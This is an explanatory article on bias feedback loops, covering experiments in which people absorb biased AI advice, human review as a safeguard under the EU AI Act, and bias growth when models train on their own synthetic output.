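Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some police assessments of individuals, but does not name software that predicts where crimes will happen.

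Under the original timetable, Article 15 was to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

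## People who become more biased by working with a biased system

The people who use a system can also be part of a feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Glickman and Sharot reported that a neural network trained on people's slightly biased judgements exaggerated the bias. New participants who worked with the network became more biased themselves. This is a problem for fairness because laws and employers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In a 2025 hiring experiment, people who chose candidates with help from a biased assistant mostly shared its preferences.

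### Sad faces and happy faces

Participants in the first experiment saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from an earlier study, whose researchers had blended sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so Glickman and Sharot knew the right answer for each set. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points that shrank with practice.

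The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It answered "more sad" for 65% of them, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15. The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when trained on the correct answers instead.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, changing just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point bias, it labelled every set "more sad". If the faces give no clue to the label, the best guess is always the slightly more common label, as with the unclear photographs of cooks.

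Another 50 people then worked with the network. When working alone beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 rounds with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They switched in 33% of the rounds where the network disagreed. They also became more likely to answer "more sad" before seeing the network's answer, from 51% of the time in the first 50 rounds to 61% in the last 50, so they had learned the network's bias as well as deferring to its answers.

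The experiment ran the feedback loop only once. Nobody trained a second network on the more biased answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing.

### Why people learned less from one another

Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Fifty more people worked with those answers and showed no learned bias. The researchers misled two further groups of 50 about whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

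| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The network's answers were more biased than people's, and Glickman and Sharot argue that these answers were also less noisy, which makes a pattern easier to learn. How an answer was labeled also affected people's responses. When they thought an AI disagreed with them, they changed their own answer about a third of the time, whether the other answer really came from an AI or from a person.

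Deferring to the network was reasonable for anyone judging by accuracy. The network was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people it had learned from, although its bias was five times as large.

The effect of the label may not be general. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people received the same advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and found that they changed their beliefs by similar amounts under either label.

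### Accurate, noisy and biased advice

A second experiment tested whether people would pick up a bias they didn't already have. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, working with each of three algorithms for 30 rounds. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm's before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it.

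On their own, people overestimated by an average of 0.6 points, which rose to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm. The noisy algorithm had no significant effect, so the direction of the errors mattered, not just their size. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-ups with 50 people each, longer exposure had larger effects. People who worked only with the biased algorithm had an average bias of 5.0 points, and those who worked only with the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points.

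Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two had influenced them equally. That comparison depends on how the researchers put a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale. Still, if people don't notice a biased system's influence, they have little reason to correct for it.

The third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, the image generator described above. When prompted for a financial manager, it generated white men 85% of the time. In each trial, fifty participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They completed 100 trials before viewing the generated pictures and 100 after. The generated pictures appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds.

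The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group of 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%. The researchers had told participants that the pictures showed financial managers, so some participants may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. Participants also made the second round of choices right after they saw the pictures, so the result doesn't show a lasting change in anyone's beliefs.

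### Choosing job candidates with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people would correct a biased hiring assistant (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Their 528 participants completed 1,526 usable screening tasks covering 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person.

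The researchers simulated the assistant, so they could control its bias. They based the moderate version on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. Participants had three places to fill from two equal pairs, so they always had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated results for high-status jobs.

| Assistant's recommendations | How often it favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
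|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderately biased assistant's preferences almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. If participants favour white candidates 90% of the time, each white candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each equally qualified non-white candidate has a 55% chance. That is an impact ratio of 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio is 0.71 with the moderate bias and 0.99 with no assistant.

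The four candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the assistant's advice. The study therefore doesn't show that people would pick a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended them. But candidates are often closely matched in hiring, and a reviewer who follows the model only in those cases can still pass on most of its bias.

Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI significantly affected the results. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised and discounted the familiar kind of bias but failed to notice the unfamiliar kind.

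Taking an Implicit Association Test on race and social status before screening candidates seemed to help. Participants who took the test first selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job up to 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. The test seems to have made choices less stereotyped in general, which is different from making people less likely to follow the assistant.

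### Warnings, and what happens when the AI is switched off

No independent team appears to have repeated the face experiment, but related studies have tested parts of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente Holgado and Matute, 2023) found that people who had worked with a biased system on a simulated medical task kept reproducing its bias after they no longer had its help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, April 2026) reported three more experiments, with 616 people in total, that tested whether a warning would prevent this.

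Participants sorted images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common. The AI always misclassified one kind of image, which had a 60/40 split, and was right about the rest. After 60 rounds the researchers switched it off, and participants did 25 more rounds alone.

In the second experiment, people who received no warning misclassified about 30% of those images with the AI on and 28% with it off. A one-sentence warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes roughly halved both figures. In the third experiment, warned participants still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

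Wording mattered in the first experiment. Telling people that 20% of the recommendations were wrong reduced errors on the affected images to 13%, compared with 29% for people who had no information. Telling them that 80% were right reduced errors to 20%, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The uninformed group later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet many of them had still followed it on the images where it failed.

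*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Participants' stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

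Other results suggest that AI's influence has limits. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, while a third group had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The study tested a single conversation about money, so it is weak evidence about learning a bias over hundreds of rounds.

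*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for an effect outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters' errors did not become more like those of language models after ChatGPT's release. The two error patterns already had a correlation of 0.87, probably because the models had learned from the same news and commentary as the forecasters, so they had little room to converge. Forecasters may also have learned to correct for the models' mistakes, or the mix of questions may have changed.

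It is uncertain how long an acquired bias lasts. The hiring sessions took about 25 minutes, and Vicente and Matute measured the remaining bias only minutes after switching off the AI. Most of the experiments also used paid online volunteers. A professional who handles similar cases for years might learn to spot a system's errors, or might absorb more of its bias. Vicente and Matute cite one case study in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally picked up its criteria.

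### Human review as a safeguard

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact areas to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Vicente and Matute point out that the Act does not define adequate oversight. A person is supposed to correct the model when it is wrong or unfair, but in the hiring experiment, people were unbiased on their own and adopted the assistant's bias when they worked with it. If an employer promised that human review would prevent discrimination and got the same result, that would be a bias-intent mismatch, even if somebody had read every résumé.

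An auditor can't tell whether human review works from how often reviewers agree with a model, because they will also agree with a good model. The auditor would have to compare their decisions with those they make on similar cases without the model. Measuring accuracy alone can also miss the model's influence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that giving people a recommendation made them more willing to say "yes" while their overall performance stayed the same. Experts shifted as much as novices.

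One remedy is to show reviewers how biased the model may be. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make simulated parole decisions. Their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they had AI advice and a chart of its possible ethnic bias than when they decided unaided. But the researchers had balanced the advice and generated the bias figures at random, so the study doesn't show that such a chart would help people correct a model that really was biased.

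Another remedy is to collect the human judgement before anyone sees the model's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

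Berger and colleagues measured accuracy, not fairness, and their results suggest a risk for groups that the AI serves badly. Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who had already formed an opinion rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but the second person sided against a wrong AI in only 47% of disagreements, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. If these averages held for every group, then for each one:

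change in accuracy = 10.4 × share of cases the AI gets right − 11.9 × share it gets wrong

If the AI is right in 90% of cases for one group and 60% for another, accuracy would rise by 8.2 points for the first group and 1.5 for the second, widening the gap between them by nearly 7 points. A group would be worse off than under ordinary advice if the AI was right in less than about 53% of its cases. Keeping the judgements independent stops the model from influencing the first reviewer, but an institution would still have to check the model's accuracy for each group before giving it a vote.

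## Models trained on their own output

The experiment with sad and happy faces ran its feedback loop only once. When a model's output reaches the internet, the loop can repeat many times, because developers may collect the model's text and labels, known as synthetic data, to train the next model. Taori and Hashimoto proved that bias in a simple version of this loop has a limit if people keep adding fresh labels and each model stays close to its training data. In experiments on small models, the bias has sometimes grown a lot, sometimes barely changed, and sometimes fallen. Researchers know much less about the largest current models.

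Concern about models learning from their own output predates chatbots. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation software because they feared the software would learn from its own translations online.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto imagine a developer whose model tags photographs. People label the first images, and the developer trains a model on them. In each later round, people label m new images and the current model labels another k, perhaps because some users accept its suggested tags. The developer adds all of these to the collection and trains a new model from scratch.

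They follow a single figure from round to round, such as the share of people the model labels as women. The calibration error, δ, is the difference between that figure in a model's predictions and in its training data. This differs from the calibration of scores described in the first section, and the version of the paper published in 2023 renames the condition "uniform faithfulness". The theorem says that in every round:

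distance between the predictions and the human labels ≤ [(m + k) / m] × δ

To see where the formula comes from, suppose each model's bias is δ greater than that of its training data. After many rounds, model-made labels are k / (m + k) of the collection. If the bias has stopped growing and the model is now x points away from the human labels, then the whole collection is k / (m + k) × x points away, and training adds another δ:

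x = [k / (m + k)] × x + δ

The solution is x = δ × (m + k) / m. If the model supplies 80% of new labels, x is 5 times δ. With a δ of 1 point, the first model is off by 1 point. If the developer kept only the latest round of data, the second model would be off by 1.8 points and the third by 2.44, and the error would level off at 5 points. Keeping the older data slows this growth but doesn't change the limit.

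The limit is useful only if δ is small. In Taori and Hashimoto's imSitu test, the first model raised women's share from 70% to 90%, an error of 20 points. Multiplying by 5 gives a limit of 100 points, but women's share can rise only 30 points from 70%, so the theorem rules out nothing. Even if people supplied half of the new labels, the limit would be 40 points. They would have to supply more than two-thirds to rule out a model that labels everyone a woman. If they supplied none, there would be no limit.

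The proof also assumes that the model can change the labels but not which images people collect, so the theorem doesn't cover police software that affects where officers look for crime. New human labels must follow the same pattern as the original ones, which may not hold if people pick up the model's bias. The error must stay within δ whatever labels the images end up with, and must not increase as the collection grows. Taori and Hashimoto also treat each round's data as a fresh sample, a simplification they expect to matter little when there are many examples.

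### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the loop on three tasks. The first used small pictures of animals and vehicles in the style of CIFAR, a standard image collection. Half of the pictures showed dogs, and the researchers tracked the share of pictures the model labeled "dog". After 90 rounds, this share had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the training set had grown from 50,000 pictures to 500,000.

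The growing collection also helped control the bias. When the researchers trained each new model on only 50,000 pictures drawn at random from it, the bias grew more and came closer to the theorem's limit.

On imSitu, in activities dominated by women, the share of people labelled as women rose from 90% to 97% after 16 rounds when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. Most of the amplification had therefore happened in the first model, before any feedback. In activities where 20% to 40% of the people were women, the share the model labelled as women fell below 10%.

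The third task was to complete sentences, some of them toxic, using GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, with beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. Beam search therefore resembles argmax prediction. The model supplied 80% of the new sentence endings for 13 rounds.

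| Measure | Human text | Sampling, first model | Sampling, last model | Beam search, first model | Beam search, last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic endings | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per ending | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The first model was already less toxic than its training data, and feedback with beam search reduced its toxicity further. A feedback loop can therefore reduce a harmful behavior, although a developer who wanted the model to match human text would still count this change as growing error.

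The researchers counted quotation marks because repetitive endings tended to be full of them. With beam search, the increase exceeded the theorem's predicted limit. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, and the true value could be larger, so this doesn't disprove the theorem. But developers can't rely on a limit estimated this way.

### Biographies written by the model

The gap between groups can widen before a model gets noticeably worse at other tasks. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report this for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had it generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

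The model generated the text in two ways. In the seeded version, it received the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest, on average about half of the text. In the few-shot version, it received three real biographies from one profession and wrote a new one.

To test for bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They combined the 28 results into one score:

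gap score = √(average of the squared gaps)

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half the professions had a gap of 20 points and the rest had none, the score would be about 14, while the average gap would be 10.

The table also includes a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. All versions start from the model trained once on the human text.

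| Extra rounds | Gap score, seeded | Gap score, few-shot | Gap score, human text | Ability, seeded | Ability, few-shot | Ability, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 42.0% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 35.5% | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 33.8% | 26.9% | 34.6% |
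| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1% | 24.6% | – |

After one seeded round, the gap score rose by 2.7 points, while general ability hardly changed. The control's gap score fell slightly, but the score was above 13.2 in every synthetic round, including ten more that each started from a fresh copy of the model. The synthetic text therefore seems to have caused the increase.

After four extra rounds, the control model, trained on human text, had lost almost as much ability as the seeded model, so most of the seeded model's decline probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whoever wrote them. Only the few-shot model did much worse than the control.

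By the fifth round, the few-shot gap score had almost returned to its starting value, but the model had also become less accurate. Its general ability score had fallen to 24.6%, about what it would get by guessing among four answers, and its accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that guessed every profession at random would have no gap between men and women, so a gap can shrink just because a model has become worse for everyone.

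The rise in the first seeded round came mostly from two professions. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 points to 39.9, and the gap for physicians from 14.8 to 29.0. If those two gaps had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen only to about 13.7. The physicians' gap was 14.8, 5.1, 43.7 and 11.8 in the next four rounds. The nurses' gap grew more steadily, and by the end the model was 43 points less accurate for male nurses than for female ones. But the gap for interior designers, which the paper also presents as an example of amplification, ended smaller than it began.

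Other tests gave mixed results too. One measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical alternative. In the seeded version, this rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%. On another test of stereotyped associations, the score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The paper gives a single figure for each round, without error bars, and fairness can vary considerably between training runs. There is fairly good evidence that synthetic text increased the gap, but only weak evidence that the gap grew steadily.

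Proskurina and colleagues also emphasise that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, improved as fairness got worse. But they measured it on the text used for training in that round, so the improvement may show only that the model could easily predict its own writing.

### Political slant and incoherent text

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety in models trained on generated data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, argue that model collapse and the growth of bias have different causes. They used American political articles, a third each from outlets rated left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. They split the articles into short blocks and had GPT-2 write a continuation of each. They then trained GPT-2 on the continuations, had it write new ones, and repeated this for ten generations. A separate model classified the political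 leaning of the generated text.

Before this training, about 47% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 5% were left-leaning. After it trained on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share rose to about 54%, then peaked at about 68% as the model trained on its own output. In one example, the model gradually turned an article about the political difficulties of Donald Trump's immigration policy into praise of Trump's character.

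The writing also got worse, and by the tenth generation it was largely incoherent. To separate this decline from the growth in bias, Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with numbers instead of text. The true average was 0.5, but each estimate gave extra weight to values favoured by the previous one, starting from an estimate with an average of 0.6. Over ten rounds the estimates drifted towards 0.6, even though each used 10,000 numbers. Without the weighting, they stayed close to 0.5. Bias can therefore grow without the sampling errors that usually drive model collapse.

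Across 66 versions of GPT-2, changes in the weights of 553 of the model's 9,216 neurons were significantly correlated with changes in political slant, but only one neuron's weight changes were correlated with text quality. This is consistent with slant and text quality having separate causes, though a correlation can't show that those neurons produced the slant. The political classifier was trained on real articles, so it is less reliable on nearly incoherent text than on the early generations.

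### When the labels hide the damage

An auditor who tests a model against synthetic labels may miss a loss of accuracy and fairness. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps between the artificial colour groups grew. But each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate, with no gap in error rates, when scored against its predecessor's labels.

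They then added a chain of image generators, each trained on pictures from the previous one. With photographs of celebrities, one sex eventually disappeared from the generated images, according to the classifier that labelled them.

The outcome was hard to predict from the original data, and knowing which group was larger was not enough. On one set of digits, a chain of generators converged on a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the class the researchers had called beneficial, and both colour groups remained well represented. On the other set, the majority group came to dominate that class.

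### Keeping human data

The theorem suggests a simple remedy, which is to have people provide more of the new labels. Raising their share from 20% to 50% cuts the factor from 5 to 2. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, this more than halved the growth in "dog" answers, but on imSitu the final figure was only two points lower. Human labels added later can do little to reduce amplification already present in the first model.

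Wang and colleagues added a random 10% of the original human articles to each round of training. The right-leaning share ended at about 42%, lower than before the experiment, and the text stayed more coherent. The theorem would give a worst-case factor of 10 for a 10% human share, so it could not have guaranteed this result, but a loop can do much better than the worst case.

Accumulating data, which means adding each new synthetic set to all of the earlier ones instead of replacing them, gave a similar result, about 43%. If every set is the same size, human text still makes up one-eleventh of the data, or 9%, after ten rounds, which is almost as much as under the 10% rule. But that share keeps shrinking unless someone adds new human data, so if the loop continues long enough, accumulation only postpones the problem.

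In a second set-up, Wang and colleagues kept human articles, all from centrist outlets, in the training data. The right-leaning share still rose from about 73% to 88%. They warn that keeping the original data may fail if those data are biased.

Wyllie and colleagues found that an even mix of real and synthetic images greatly slowed the damage. But the real data became less representative when they also simulated a sampling loop, in which people leave a service that works badly for them.

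Starting each round from a fresh copy of the model is a weaker remedy. Proskurina and colleagues report that it partly reduced the growth in bias. The highest gap score fell from 20.4 to 18.3 in the seeded version, but it rose from 18.8 to 19.7 in the few-shot version. Fresh copies preserved much more general ability, with final scores of 39% and 37% instead of 32% and 25%.

### Sampling and choosing what to train on

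Sampling kept GPT-2's punctuation much steadier than beam search did, but it doesn't always stop bias from growing. Wang and colleagues generated political articles with nucleus sampling and with two methods that favour the most probable text, and the share of right-leaning articles rose with all three. Sampling preserves the balance only if the model has learned the right probabilities and the sampling method doesn't change them.

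Most practical methods change them slightly. Nucleus sampling drops the least likely words. Proskurina and colleagues used a setting called temperature, T, which changes the odds of one word over another:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves a model's word probabilities unchanged. The researchers used 0.9, which makes likely words a little more likely. Suppose a model choosing between "she" and "he" picks "she" 67% of the time. One round at 0.9 raises this to 68%. If each new model exactly matches the proportions in its training data and nobody adds human text, the share reaches 76% after five rounds and 88% after ten. The researchers did not test whether this effect contributed to their results, but the calculation shows how a change too small to notice in one model can become large over repeated rounds.

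A stranger remedy is to overfit the model deliberately. Some image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly behave like samplers, so Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as long to see if the same would happen with text. With beam search, the last model used 0.8 quotation marks per ending instead of 5.7. But the overfitted model was much worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of the five-token sequences it wrote also appeared in its training data. When Wang and colleagues tried overfitting, it slowed the political drift in early generations but didn't prevent it later, and it made the writing even worse.

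A developer can also choose which synthetic examples to use. Wyllie and colleagues tested a method that draws more images than each training step needs, then selects a set with the groups and labels as balanced as possible. This reduced unfairness on the coloured digits and the celebrity photographs. It didn't help on a collection of faces from seven racial groups, because the first generator produced too few usable images of most groups to select from.

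On one dataset of digits, the method kept narrowing the gap in positive predictions after the 15th generation, but the gap in error rates began to widen. Wyllie and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in their simulation but say this may be the wrong target in a real case.

### From small experiments to current models

Developers now train models on model-written text deliberately, as well as by accident when they collect data from the web. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, points out that some methods for improving language models use them to generate training examples for later models. The loop in these experiments therefore broadly resembles real practice.

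The experimental details are less realistic. The language models were GPT-2 and a model with half a billion parameters, each trained on one narrow kind of text at a time. Taori and Hashimoto reached the same conclusions when they repeated their text experiment on larger versions of GPT-2, but even those are very small by current standards. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may respond differently, and that filtering the synthetic text could substantially change the results. A developer who discards poor examples and mixes the rest with varied human writing creates a much weaker feedback loop than one who trains a model only on biographies it generated.

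Filtering could also make bias harder to find. Biderman and colleagues say it is still unknown whether synthetic data compounds bias or "launders" it, leaving text that looks clean but still passes on the same associations. To find out, researchers could train copies of a model with different shares of synthetic text, then test them on the same human data.

Even then, a developer would need to know m and k to apply the theorem. Developers can count the human and synthetic examples in a planned loop, but they usually can't tell how much of the text they collect from the web was written by a model.
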